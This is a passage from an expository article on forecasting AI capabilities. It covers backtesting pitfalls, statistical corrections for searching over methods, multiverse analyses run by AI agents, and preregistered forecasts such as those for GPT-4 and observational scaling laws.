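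Pimpale and colleagues had identified the probable cause in advance. They fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through more pretraining, and warned that reasoning models such as o1 might make progress faster than forecast. Their backtest could not have detected this because it ended in September 2024, the month OpenAI released the first preview of o1.

### Predicting averages and predicting backwards

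David Owen had already tested training compute as a predictor in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), which related compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of hundreds of tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the average score across tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. We would expect this if each task has its own quirks. If forecasts for 100 tasks each miss by about 20 points, and the misses are independent, the forecast for the average misses by only about 2 points. But averaging does not cancel errors that all the tasks share.

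Pimpale and colleagues also took their compute measure from Owen. Companies often train a small model on extra data because small models are cheaper to run, but the resulting model performs worse than its raw training compute would suggest. Owen's adjustment instead uses the smallest amount of training compute that could have produced an equally accurate model. It does not count the compute that reasoning models use while answering, so it is better suited to the period before those models became common.

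Kwa and colleagues at METR tested in the opposite direction, checking whether their 172-day trend for 2023 to 2025 "retrodicts" the horizons of earlier models. They found that it did, within the margin of error.

That margin is wide. GPT-2 came out about 1,490 days before GPT-4. If this line and the 207-day line for the whole period meet at GPT-4, then going back to GPT-2 gives

1,490 ÷ 172 ≈ 8.7 doublings

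1,490 ÷ 207 ≈ 7.2 doublings

The two lines therefore imply horizons for GPT-2 that differ by a factor of about 2.8. The check makes it unlikely that growth was several times slower before 2023 than afterwards, but it cannot rule out a moderate speed-up. One strength of the check is that it used different tasks for the two periods. However, it is an easier test than a forecast because everyone already knew that GPT-2 was far weaker than GPT-4.

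### How later knowledge gets into a backtest

An analyst who hides all the later scores can still let later knowledge influence the test. This problem, called leakage, usually makes a method look better than it would have been at the time.

The choice of benchmark can leak later information into a test on past data. The first of Pimpale and colleagues' splits begins in January 2024, but MMLU-Pro appeared in June 2024, so nobody could have forecast scores on it at the time of the split. Benchmark designers also know roughly what current models can do and choose questions that are neither trivial nor impossible for them. Scores then tend to fall in the middle of the scale, where an S-curve is easiest to fit. METR likewise wrote its shortest tasks knowing that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail all the longer ones.

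A model's score on an index can change after the model is released. Its Elo rating, for example, depends on which other models are in the pool and on votes that people cast months later. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated the principal component for each split from the data available by then, but their appendix lists only one Elo rating per model. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had slightly different ratings. Old scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also shift.

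The forecasting method may itself be newer than the data used to test it. Pimpale and colleagues took the idea of using a principal component from a May 2024 paper, which appeared after most of the models in their test had come out. Kwa and colleagues say that they used their robustness checks to help choose their method. Both decisions were sensible, but neither method was tested on data that its designers had not seen.

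Analysts also use the same test period repeatedly. Pimpale and colleagues tried four predictors and six complete routes on the same few months of 2024, and anyone who now tries a seventh route on this leaderboard knows which of the first six did well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of what AI benchmarks predict, similarly chose the best of several statistical methods by its error on held-out data, and warns that the reported errors "carry the optimism of that choice". Its main comparison used the same method on both sides, so the choice could not favour either.

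Some models are missing altogether. Pimpale and colleagues collected data on 51 models but dropped 13 because nobody had published the size of their training data. Only the compute predictor needs that figure, but the tests of Elo and release date left out the same 13 models. Most of them are Mistral's models or other developers' versions of those models, so they are not a random sample. At METR, Kwa and colleagues could not test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI no longer offers, so they tested the closest available substitutes and gave them the original release dates. OpenAI advertises the substitutes as equivalent, but if they are better than the originals, the early horizons are too long and growth looks slower than it was.

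Most of these leaks are hard to measure. An analyst can avoid some of them by saving dated copies of every index and limit another by fixing the test's rules beforehand. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, for example, uses a rule written in advance to determine which new models to predict. Precautions like these cannot remove analysts' knowledge of which methods worked.

### Why many forecasts can amount to few tests

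A long test period can produce many forecasts. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) reserves the last 20 years of data for testing. An expanding window gives 20 forecasts of one year ahead, 19 of two years ahead, and so on down to one forecast of 20 years ahead, for a total of 210.

Most of these forecasts overlap. Of the 11 that look ten years ahead, the first covers years 1 to 10 and the second covers years 2 to 11, so they share nine years. An unexpected jump in year 5 would spoil the first five. Only the first and last cover entirely separate periods.

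Suppose that each year brings an independent surprise and that a ten-year error is the sum of ten of them. Two forecasts that start k years apart then have errors with a correlation of 1 − k/10. The effective sample size is then

11² ÷ (sum of the correlations between all pairs) = 121 ÷ 77 ≈ 1.6

The sum includes each pair in both orders and each forecast paired with itself. By this measure, 11 ten-year forecasts are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

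The time-horizon series starts in 2019 and covered about six years when Kwa and colleagues published it. If an analyst needs the first two years to fit a trend, the remaining four or so allow two non-overlapping two-year forecasts and no five-year forecast. Testing every month instead of every year would produce many more forecasts, but from the same few years of history. The fits also overlap, because an expanding window includes the earliest models every time. If those models are unusual, they affect every forecast in the backtest.

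### A contest between laws of progress

Other technologies have longer records than AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. Each series gives the cost of a unit of the technology and the amount produced over 10 to 39 years. The two best-known laws are

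Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−m × time)

Wright's law: cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

In this general form, Moore's law makes progress depend only on time, while Wright's law makes it depend on production experience. Goddard's law uses annual production, and the others combine these predictors or add a one-year delay.

For each year, the team fitted every law to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and measured the errors on a logarithmic scale. Nordhaus's law, which uses both time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but gave such large and erratic errors on later data that the team dropped it from the comparison. The other five performed similarly, with Wright's law best and Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse on short-range forecasts, and a law with an extra parameter did worse on long-range ones, probably because it overfitted. Differences between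 technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws, so a forecaster would gain more from knowing how predictable a technology is than from choosing the best law.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike for a simple reason. In most of the 62 series, cumulative production grew roughly exponentially:

cumulative production = A × e^(g × time)

If production grows exponentially at rate g, solving its growth equation for time and substituting into Moore's law gives Wright's law, with w = m ÷ g. The two laws then make the same forecasts, so a backtest cannot distinguish them. Their forecasts differ only when production stops growing at a steady rate, and the data contain too few such cases to show which law is more accurate.

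Release date and training compute are hard to tell apart as predictors while compute grows exponentially, because a straight line in log compute is then also a straight line in time. To find out which predictor is better, researchers need data from periods when compute growth speeds up or slows down.

The test also favored Wright's law by using the production levels that actually followed, which a real forecaster would not know. The law forecasts cost at a given level of production, so someone forecasting the future has to predict production first, and errors in that prediction add to the total error. A backtest that uses the actual compute of later AI models favors compute over release date in the same way.

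Even with 62 technologies, the statistical analysis required judgement. Errors were correlated over time and between laws, and the team chose a model of those errors after comparing many possibilities. The analysis also included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken data, which excluded any that soon disappeared.

### Four predictors or twenty-four

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tested whether more predictors improve forecasts. They used 1.74 million records of electronic components to track 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they forecast whether the best products would improve by more than about 26%.

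Their baseline used four predictors from the frontier's history: two measures of its recent change, its current level and the time since its last big advance. The larger version added 20 predictors describing the rest of the market, including competition between manufacturers, growth in the number of products and movement among products below the frontier. The researchers fitted both versions to earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023.

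The extra predictors made the forecasts worse. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen advance above a randomly chosen non-advance. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Adding the 20 predictors lowered the AUC in 15 of the 19 years, and by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074). The largest drop was in 2009, from 0.54 to 0.28, but only four advances happened that year. Without 2009, the average drop was still 0.030. With gradient boosting, a more flexible method, adding the predictors lowered the AUC by 0.039 to 0.046.

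The larger version was also overconfident. Advances it gave a 20% to 30% chance happened 11% of the time, and those it gave a 30% to 40% chance happened 10% of the time.

Even the smaller version did poorly against a simpler baseline. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.0980, compared with 0.1048 for the larger version. Advances happened in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or 10.9%. Someone who gave that same probability every time would have scored

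0.109 × (1 − 0.109) ≈ 0.097

That forecaster would have needed to know the overall rate in advance, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But it suggests that using the four history variables improved little, if at all, on simply predicting the average rate, at least by this score.

The result applies to one set of predictors, taken from product catalogues. These contain no sales figures, research budgets or information about what customers need, any of which might predict advances better. Some of the added predictors also had many missing values, and the earliest fits had only 55 cases for up to 24 predictors. Forecasters of frontier AI usually have even fewer cases. Kwa and colleagues, for example, had 12 frontier models. Forecasters who add predictors to such small datasets risk the same loss of accuracy and have much less data to detect it.

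## Statistical corrections for having searched

A backtest that compares several methods always produces a winner, even if none of the methods has any skill. Econometricians have developed corrections for the number of methods tried, but they designed most of these corrections for financial markets, which have thousands of daily prices. An AI forecaster may have only a dozen frontier models and a handful of test periods.

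### The Reality Check

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares searching for a good method to a swindle. A newsletter writer tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the people who got the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After several months, a fairly large group has seen only correct predictions. To judge the record, they would need to know how many predictions the writer sent out.

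White's test uses that information. For each method and each test period, the analyst calculates

improvement = baseline error − method's error

The null hypothesis is that no method beats the baseline, so that even the best one has an expected improvement of zero or less. The test has four steps:

1. Average each method's improvement over the test periods and keep the largest average.
2. Draw a new set of test periods at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and use the same draw for every method.
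3. Subtract each method's original average from its average in the new draw, and keep the largest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 500 or 1,000. The corrected p-value is the share of draws in which the largest difference is at least as big as the average kept in step 1.

Subtracting each method's average lead over the baseline makes the two equal on average, so any lead that remains in a resample is luck. The analyst draws the same periods for every method to preserve the similarities between methods, so a near-copy of another method adds little to the correction. If neighbouring periods tend to have similar errors, the analyst draws blocks of consecutive periods.

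White tried the test on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. He built 29 indicators of the kind that traders use and fitted a model to each of the 3,654 possible sets of three. The baseline forecast was the average past return. Over 758 trading days, the best model's mean squared error was about 1.2% lower than the baseline's. If White had tried only that model, the p-value would have been 0.107, close to the conventional limits for statistical significance. Correcting for the other 3,653 models raised it to 0.367.

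A second researcher can continue a search without rerunning the first one if she has the best result so far, the random draws, and the largest difference from each draw. AI forecasters could pass on a search in this way, but only if they also record the attempts they abandon. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, by Sullivan, Timmermann and White, addresses the problem of other people's searches for stock-trading rules. An earlier study had tested 26 rules, but these may have been chosen because they were already known to work. The paper therefore tests a larger set of rules on 100 years of daily prices.

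### Five methods before and after correction

In this invented example, an analyst backtests five methods over four half-years. The baseline misses by 10 points every time. The table shows each method's error in points.

| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.35 |
| B | 13 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 0.10 |
| C | 9 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
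| D | 4 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 0.20 |
| E | 14 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 11 | −0.10 |

Method A wins with an average improvement of 3.5 points. There are only 4⁴ = 256 ways to draw four periods, so we can go through all of them. If A had been the only method, its average would exceed the original by at least 3.5 points in 11 draws:

11 ÷ 256 ≈ 4.3%

When we take the largest difference among all five methods, it reaches 3.5 points in 40 draws:

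40 ÷ 256 ≈ 15.6%

After the correction, the result no longer passes a 5% test. If the five methods were independent, A's p-value of 0.043 would have been corrected to 1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵, or about 20%. The correction here is milder partly because D's errors are positively correlated with A's. Leaving D out would not change the result.

Even 15.6% is too optimistic, because four values are too few to estimate reliably how much a method's errors vary, and resampling them adds no information. An ordinary t-test, which accounts for the small sample, gives A a p-value of about 11% before any correction for the search. White proved that his method works as the number of test periods grows large, but here there are only four.

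His procedure also keeps the fitted parameters fixed while it redraws the periods. This saves a lot of computing but ignores the errors in those parameters, which are large when a trend is fitted to a few AI models. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews versions for cases where such errors are too large to ignore.

### When hopeless methods join the search

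If the analyst adds a sixth method, F, with errors of 35, 5, 30 and 10 points, the p-value for the winner, A, rises from 16% to 43%. F was never likely to win, since its average error of 20 points is twice the baseline's. But the Reality Check first adjusts F's average error to match the baseline's, and F's errors vary so much that it then often produces the largest difference.

*Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses* (Hansen, 2003) showed that this is a general weakness. The Reality Check is sensitive to poor and irrelevant models and misses real advantages more often than necessary. Hansen's revised test divides each method's improvement by its own variability, so that erratic methods don't dominate, and uses the data to identify methods that are clearly worse than the baseline. In the example, leaving F at its own poor average is enough to bring the p-value back down to 17%. Hansen's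 2005 article *A test for superior predictive ability* gave the revised test the name that econometricians now use.

If an analyst adds methods that nobody would use to a comparison of AI forecasts, such as a linear trend in hours for time horizons, the original test could fail to detect a good method. Hansen's version mostly removes that problem, but only if the data show which methods are poor, and four test periods are enough to identify only the very poor ones.

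### Keeping every method that might be best

Both tests check whether any method beats the baseline. A forecaster who is already sure that one does may want to know which method to use. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a procedure that produces a list of methods instead of a single winner. The analyst starts with all the methods and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects this, the analyst removes the worst performer and tests the rest again, stopping at the first test that fails to reject. With enough data and each test at the 5% level, the remaining set contains the best method at least 95% of the time.

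The set stays large when the data contain little information. In the five-method example, we can test equality using the gap between the best and worst averages, which is 4.5 points. After we shift all six entries (the five methods and the baseline) to the same average, a gap of at least 4.5 points appears in 100 of the 256 draws, or 39%. The procedure therefore stops at once and keeps all six, including method E, which did worse than the baseline.

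Hansen and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of American inflation. Only a few methods stayed in the set when the data came from a period of volatile inflation, but many stayed when it came from a later, smoother period. They also explained why two earlier studies had disagreed about whether anything could beat a forecast of no change. One study's no-change forecast repeated last month's inflation rate, and this method never stayed in the set. The other study's forecast used the rate over the past year, which had the smallest error of any method in the later period.

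The procedure assumes that the expected difference between two methods' errors stays constant over time. This is doubtful for AI trends because growth curves that nearly agree in the early test periods can move far apart later. The Reality Check makes a similar assumption. Refitting each method to a moving window of recent data helps with gradual change but leaves fewer AI models in each fit.

### Repeating the choice inside the backtest

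In nested cross-validation, the analyst treats the choice of method as part of the forecast. For each test period, the analyst picks the method that did best on the earlier data, uses it to forecast the period, and records the error. The average error measures how well this way of choosing works, rather than how well the method finally chosen did.

In the example, the analyst would choose A after each of the first three periods. A's errors in the second, third and fourth periods are 12, 8 and 4, which average 8 points. The skill is 0.20, compared with 0.35 when the analyst uses all four periods both to choose the method and to score it. The first period, which was A's best, now counts only towards the choice.

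A nested test uses up data. If Pimpale and colleagues had chosen among their six routes inside the backtest, they would have had to base the first choice on just one of their three splits, leaving two for scoring.

Bailey and colleagues, who calculated how easily investors can find a good-looking strategy by luck, also proposed a measure called the probability of backtest overfitting. The analyst divides the test period into blocks, chooses the method that performs best on half of them, and checks its rank on the other half. The analyst repeats this for every way of halving the blocks and reports how often the chosen method ranks below the median on the other half. If a method's rank on one half doesn't help predict its rank on the other, this should happen about 50% of the time.

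Four half-years can be split in six ways into two for choosing a method and two for testing it. In four of the splits the analyst chooses A, which ranks first, first, second and third out of five in the tests. In the other two the analyst chooses B, which ranks fourth and last, below the median both times. The probability of overfitting is therefore two in six, or 33%. The average skill of the chosen methods falls from 0.43 on the half-years used to choose them to 0.11 on the half-years used to test them.

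This measure makes more use of scarce data than a nested test because it uses each block for selection in some splits and for testing in others. But it sometimes uses later periods to choose a method for earlier ones, which no real forecaster can do. It also doesn't compare the methods with a baseline, so if five methods are all useless but one is consistently the best of them, the probability of overfitting is still zero.

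### What happened to predictors in finance

Finance researchers have enough history to see how much apparent predictive skill disappears. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Welch and Goyal re-examined variables, such as dividend yields and interest rates, that earlier papers had proposed for predicting the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets. They compared these variables' predictions with a baseline, the average past premium. Most of the variables had predicted poorly for thirty years, both in-sample and out-of-sample, and would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time.

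In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff followed 97 variables that published papers had used to pick shares. Compared with returns in each paper's original data, returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Investors could not have read the paper before it was published, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of searching. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published result and so reduced the profit available.

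The 26% figure can't simply be subtracted from the skill of every AI forecast, because it measures a drop in portfolio returns, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a forecast error or a date. The cause of the later decline in returns is also absent here, since betting on a published trend doesn't slow AI progress. Developers may even train harder for a benchmark that everyone watches, which would push scores above the trend.

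AI capability data also differ from share returns, which are mostly noise. White's best model out of 3,654 removed only about 1% of the squared error. AI capabilities have a strong trend, so a predictor chosen purely by luck will keep working as long as both it and capabilities keep rising. Searching therefore does less damage to capability forecasts if the baseline assumes no change. If the baseline is itself a trend, the differences between methods are small again, and luck can easily decide which one scores best.

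### Running every defensible analysis

Another response to forking paths is a multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the decisions that could have gone differently, finds reasonable alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs every remaining combination. A specification curve can show the results by plotting the estimates from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath.

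Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, tested how analysis choices affected the result of a study which found that news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. They varied six decisions, including which keywords identify an article about China and how many articles an outlet must have published to be included. All 144 combinations gave a positive relationship, so a reader can be fairly confident that the relationship is positive, but less confident of its strength because the uncertainty range included zero in some combinations.

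This grid shows when the 50% time horizon would reach one month of work. It extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, using three of the horizon estimates for that model and three of the doubling times given earlier.

| Doubling time | Standard horizon, 12 hours | Private tasks only, 7 h 11 min | Private tasks and noise correction, 5 h 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | April 2028 | September 2028 | November 2028 |
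| 143 days | August 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | August 2027 | October 2027 |

The nine dates span 18 months. The choices also interact, since switching from the standard horizon to the lowest one delays the forecast date by eight months at the slowest growth rate but by less than five at the fastest. An analyst who varied one choice at a time around a single starting point would see only one of these figures. The grid is simplified, since a different set of tasks might change both the doubling time and the horizon.

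Specification-curve analysis can also include a joint test, which estimates how often a curve as extreme as the observed one would appear if there were no effect. For AI trends, "no effect" would mean no growth, which can be rejected without a test. Testing against constant growth would be more interesting, but it would need many more frontier models.

### Objections to counting specifications

Six of the nine dates in the grid fall before February 2028. This share is not a probability, because the specifications are not random draws from anything, and the most common answer is no more likely to be right than a rare one. Linde and colleagues call the mistake of reading such a share as a probability the "illusion of probability". Adding a row for the 172-day doubling time would lower the share from 67% to 58% without adding any information about AI.

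Defenders of the method mostly accept this and say its purpose is to learn which decisions matter. Researchers who want a probability have to weight each specification and defend the weights, as with the growth curves earlier. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) suggests comparing the full uncertainty of each specification as well as its central estimate. Two specifications may give the same date, one with a range of one year and the other with a range of ten, but a plot of nine dates would show them as agreeing completely.

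Choosing which specifications go into the grid is itself a researcher degree of freedom, as Linde and colleagues concede. An analyst can widen the spread by adding weak specifications or narrow it by leaving out awkward ones. Linde's team recommends preregistering the important combinations. Saraceno and Calcagnì also require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. A grid that mixes dates for a 50% horizon with dates for an 80% horizon will look fragile even if every forecaster agrees on both dates.

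An error that all the specifications share is harder to deal with. Every date in the grid above depends on METR's tasks, so comparing them would not reveal a difference between those tasks and real work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) asked 150 AI agents to analyse trends in the same stock-market data independently. For trading volume, agents that counted dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. Yet all 150 fitted a trend by least squares. Among human teams given similar questions, 58% had worked with relative changes instead. No agent did so, perhaps partly because of how the instructions were worded.

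Using several data sources and several groups of analysts reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. The spread of results in a multiverse analysis is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty about method.

### AI agents that run the grid

Multiverse analyses have been rare partly because they take a lot of work. In November 2026, two studies reported that AI agents can now do most of that work. The larger study, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), used agents to re-analyse 324 finance papers. The papers all use natural experiments, which are events such as a change in trading rules that affects some companies and not others.

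The design tries to stop the agents from choosing analyses by their results. The agents that rebuild a paper's data are not allowed to estimate the effect of the event. After another agent reproduces the paper's main estimate, a further agent lists every choice that could affect it, typically 26 choices with 215 options in total. A separate auditor rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. The auditor then combines the acceptable options for the four to eight most important choices into a grid, typically of 192 specifications, and fixes the significance test. No agent estimates an alternative specification before then, and no agent may read published criticism of the paper.

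The auditor therefore knows the paper's own result but not what the alternatives will show. This safeguard would be weaker for AI forecasts because the time-horizon data and several reanalyses of them are public. A language model may have learned during training which choices give early dates, and a rule against reading criticism wouldn't undo that.

The agents ran 62,409 specifications. For the average claim of a positive or negative effect, 68% of the specifications gave the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. For 16% of the claims, the result depended on a single choice, with the claim holding in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. The most influential choice was most often the definition of the outcome, much as the choice of measure was the most influential in Epoch AI's 128 fits.

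These figures probably overstate how fragile the papers are. The agents reproduced only 42% of the original estimates, often because they could not reconstruct the same sample. For the claims they did reproduce, an average of 41% of specifications supported the claim, instead of 25%. Real effects can also lose significance when an alternative specification adds noise, and Gao and Xiao say that a credible study need not hold in every specification. Still, support for the claims fell steadily as the agents changed more of the papers' original choices. Among reproduced claims, 81% held under the paper's own specification with the grid's significance test. With one choice changed, 64% of specifications supported the claim, and with three or more changed, 47% did.

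The smaller study used ten papers whose authors had published their data and code, and the agents reproduced all ten, which removes most of the doubt about reconstruction. The share of specifications that supported the main claim at the 5% level still ranged from zero to 78%. A typical paper took about three hours of agent time and cost $56. Gao and Xiao note that their measure counts each specification once, however similar it is to the others, and does not correct for the number of tests.

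For AI forecasts, the agents would help by listing choices that the forecaster had not noticed, and by having someone other than the forecaster decide which are reasonable. They would not be needed to speed up the computing, because fitting a line to twelve points takes almost no time.

### What a dozen data points permit

We can estimate how much data the corrected tests need. In the five-method example, A's improvement over the baseline had a standard deviation of 4.4 points from one half-year to the next. Suppose that this is typical, that the half-years are independent, and that the best method's true skill is 0.2, an improvement of 2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% test, the analyst needs roughly

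one method chosen in advance: ((1.64 + 0.84) × 4.43 ÷ 2)² ≈ 30 half-years

best of five independent methods: ((2.32 + 0.84) × 4.43 ÷ 2)² ≈ 49 half-years

That is 15 years without a search and almost 25 with one. Since the data began in 2019, even a forecaster who never searched would have to wait until the 2030s. With twelve half-years of data, the corrected test could reliably detect a skill of about 0.4 or more, and with four, the skill would have to be about 0.7.

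Corrections are therefore useful for large differences. A method that captures most of a strong trend may well remain significantly better than a forecast of no change after correction. Corrections are also useful when the analyst has many separate observations across something other than time, such as tasks or technologies. Xu and colleagues could correct a leaderboard for luck because SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and the same approach can compare ways of fitting a time horizon to METR's 228 tasks. Nagy and colleagues had data on 62 technologies. Analysts can use a corrected p-value from such data to settle which method fits tasks or technologies better, but not whether AI progress will continue on its trend.

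Corrections for search are less useful for comparing trend methods that are nearly tied. When an analyst has tried five curves on a dozen models, a corrected p-value of 0.3 could mean that the curves are equally good or that a dozen models are too few to distinguish them. A reader can't tell which, and may wrongly conclude that the choice of curve doesn't matter. The dates forecast by all five curves are more informative. If they fall within three months of one another, the choice hardly matters for that forecast. If they are three years apart, the choice adds uncertainty that METR's resampling of tasks and models would have missed.

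## Forecasts registered in advance and how they scored

Unlike a statistical correction for searching, preregistration does not require a record of everything the analyst tried. The forecaster publishes the forecast and its method, with a date stamp, before anyone knows the outcome. The number of curves or predictors tried beforehand then does not matter, because data that did not yet exist cannot have influenced the choice. The drawback is that forecasters must wait for results, and may then have only one or two outcomes to learn from.

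### What a registration has to settle

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose a two-part preregistration form. Researchers complete the first part before fitting any models. It covers the question, the outcome and how they will measure it, the predictors, the training and test data, the measure of success and the baselines. They complete the second part after choosing a model but before opening the test data. It covers the method and its settings, whether they have already seen the test data, and any changes to the first part.

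An earlier study of reposts on social media shows why the form requires so much detail. With the same data and model, predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts gave an accuracy close to 100%, because very few posts get that many. Predicting the number of reposts gave an R² of about 35%. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to a definite plan. One student registered a way of filling in missing values, later decided that another was better, and kept to the plan anyway. But when the researchers asked the students what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that meant going back to the test data. Six students are a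 small sample, but it seems people can fill in the form without accepting its purpose.

For AI forecasts, the first part of the form comes too late, since the data are public and every forecaster has seen the charts. The protection has to come from models that nobody has released yet. In January 2026, for example, an analyst could have registered a forecast of METR's time horizon like this:

| Item | Entry |
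|---|---|
| Outcome | Longest 50% time horizon of any eligible model |
| Benchmark version | METR's task suite 1.1, with METR's own curve-fitting method |
| Eligible models | Public release by 31 December 2026, measured by METR by 31 March 2027 |
| Predictor | Release date |
| Curve | Exponential |
| Fitting window | Record-setting models since January 2023 |
| Baseline forecast | One doubling every 207 days from the latest record |
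| Scoring rule | Error in doublings, compared with the baseline's error |
| Dates | Registered 15 January 2026, scored 1 April 2027 |
| If the benchmark saturates | Above 16 hours, convert from the successor suite using models measured on both; with fewer than ten such models, count the forecast as unresolved |

Probability forecasts also need a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

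This entry registers a model, so anyone can run its formula on new data and, if it fails, find out which part was wrong. Other forecasters register a personal judgement, which may draw on trends, conversations and intuition. A good score for a judgement is evidence about the forecaster's skill, but nobody else can rerun the method next year.

### Formulas fixed before the models appeared

OpenAI made the best-known advance predictions of the first kind while it was training GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two of them. One was for the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, on a collection of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data. The formula was

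loss = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the error that remains however much compute is used. OpenAI fitted it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately.

Loss is not a capability that most people care about, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems:

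−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives hard problems more weight. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. Predicting the average logarithm accurately is therefore not the same as accurately predicting the headline score, which was 67% for GPT-4.

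OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely to estimate a pass rate. The most useful forecast for safety would have been one of what a large model can do that small ones can't. OpenAI divided the other 149 problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

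OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, without using partial results. It registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. But it published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders have to trust its account of when and how it made them. They also can't rerun the formulas, because the report gives neither the coefficients nor GPT-4's training compute.

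The same report describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the worked examples include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, while the test question breaks this pattern. Larger models had been doing worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for another reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. A forecaster has to predict how that probability changes with scale too, whereas a program on HumanEval either passes or fails.

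A year later, an academic team registered predictions that anyone could check. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, started from the scores of 77 open models on eight standard benchmarks. They reduced these to three principal components, which captured about 97% of the variation, and used them to predict success on harder tasks:

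log-odds of success = β₁ × S₁ + β₂ × S₂ + β₃ × S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components. For most tasks, the team fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and tested it on the 30 larger ones. The formula predicted the larger models' results better than training compute did.

In this backtest, the team used three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of its experiments, so the choice of method depended partly on results from the held-out models. The team also made the test harder on arithmetic tasks by cutting the compute limit for fitting to a quarter, because so many of the smaller models were already near perfect that prediction was trivial.

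To find out whether such choices had flattered the method, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to score them on new models four months later. There were eleven, covering four tasks that earlier researchers had called unpredictable, two benchmarks for AI agents, and mathematics and reasoning problems with and without step-by-step working. The formula for school mathematics problems with step-by-step working was

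log-odds = 5.03 × MMLU + 2.04 × ARC-C − 0.10 × HellaSwag + 0.96 × Winogrande + 1.75 × TruthfulQA − 2.39 × XWinograd + 2.58 × HumanEval − 4.77

Each name stands for a model's score on that benchmark, from 0 to 1. For Llama-2-70B, the sum is 0.42, which means a predicted success rate of 60%.

By September the team had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than most of the models in the original data. The predictions held up well on the four supposedly unpredictable tasks. For mathematics problems without step-by-step working they were "a bit off", but still better than predictions from compute. The update reports no such test for the two agent benchmarks. The team also added results on three newer benchmarks, but it fitted new formulas and set a separate compute limit for each, so these are ordinary backtests. The paper's changelog records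 small numerical changes in July after a correction, so a strict check would have to use the formulas from May.

This is the cleanest registered test of a capability model described here, and the result supports the method. But the formulas use a new model's benchmark scores to predict how it will do on another task. They don't predict when a model with those scores will arrive. Pimpale and colleagues, who built on this paper, had to add a trend over time to get dates, and their results were much less accurate. The test also ended just before reasoning models appeared.

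### Contests and surveys

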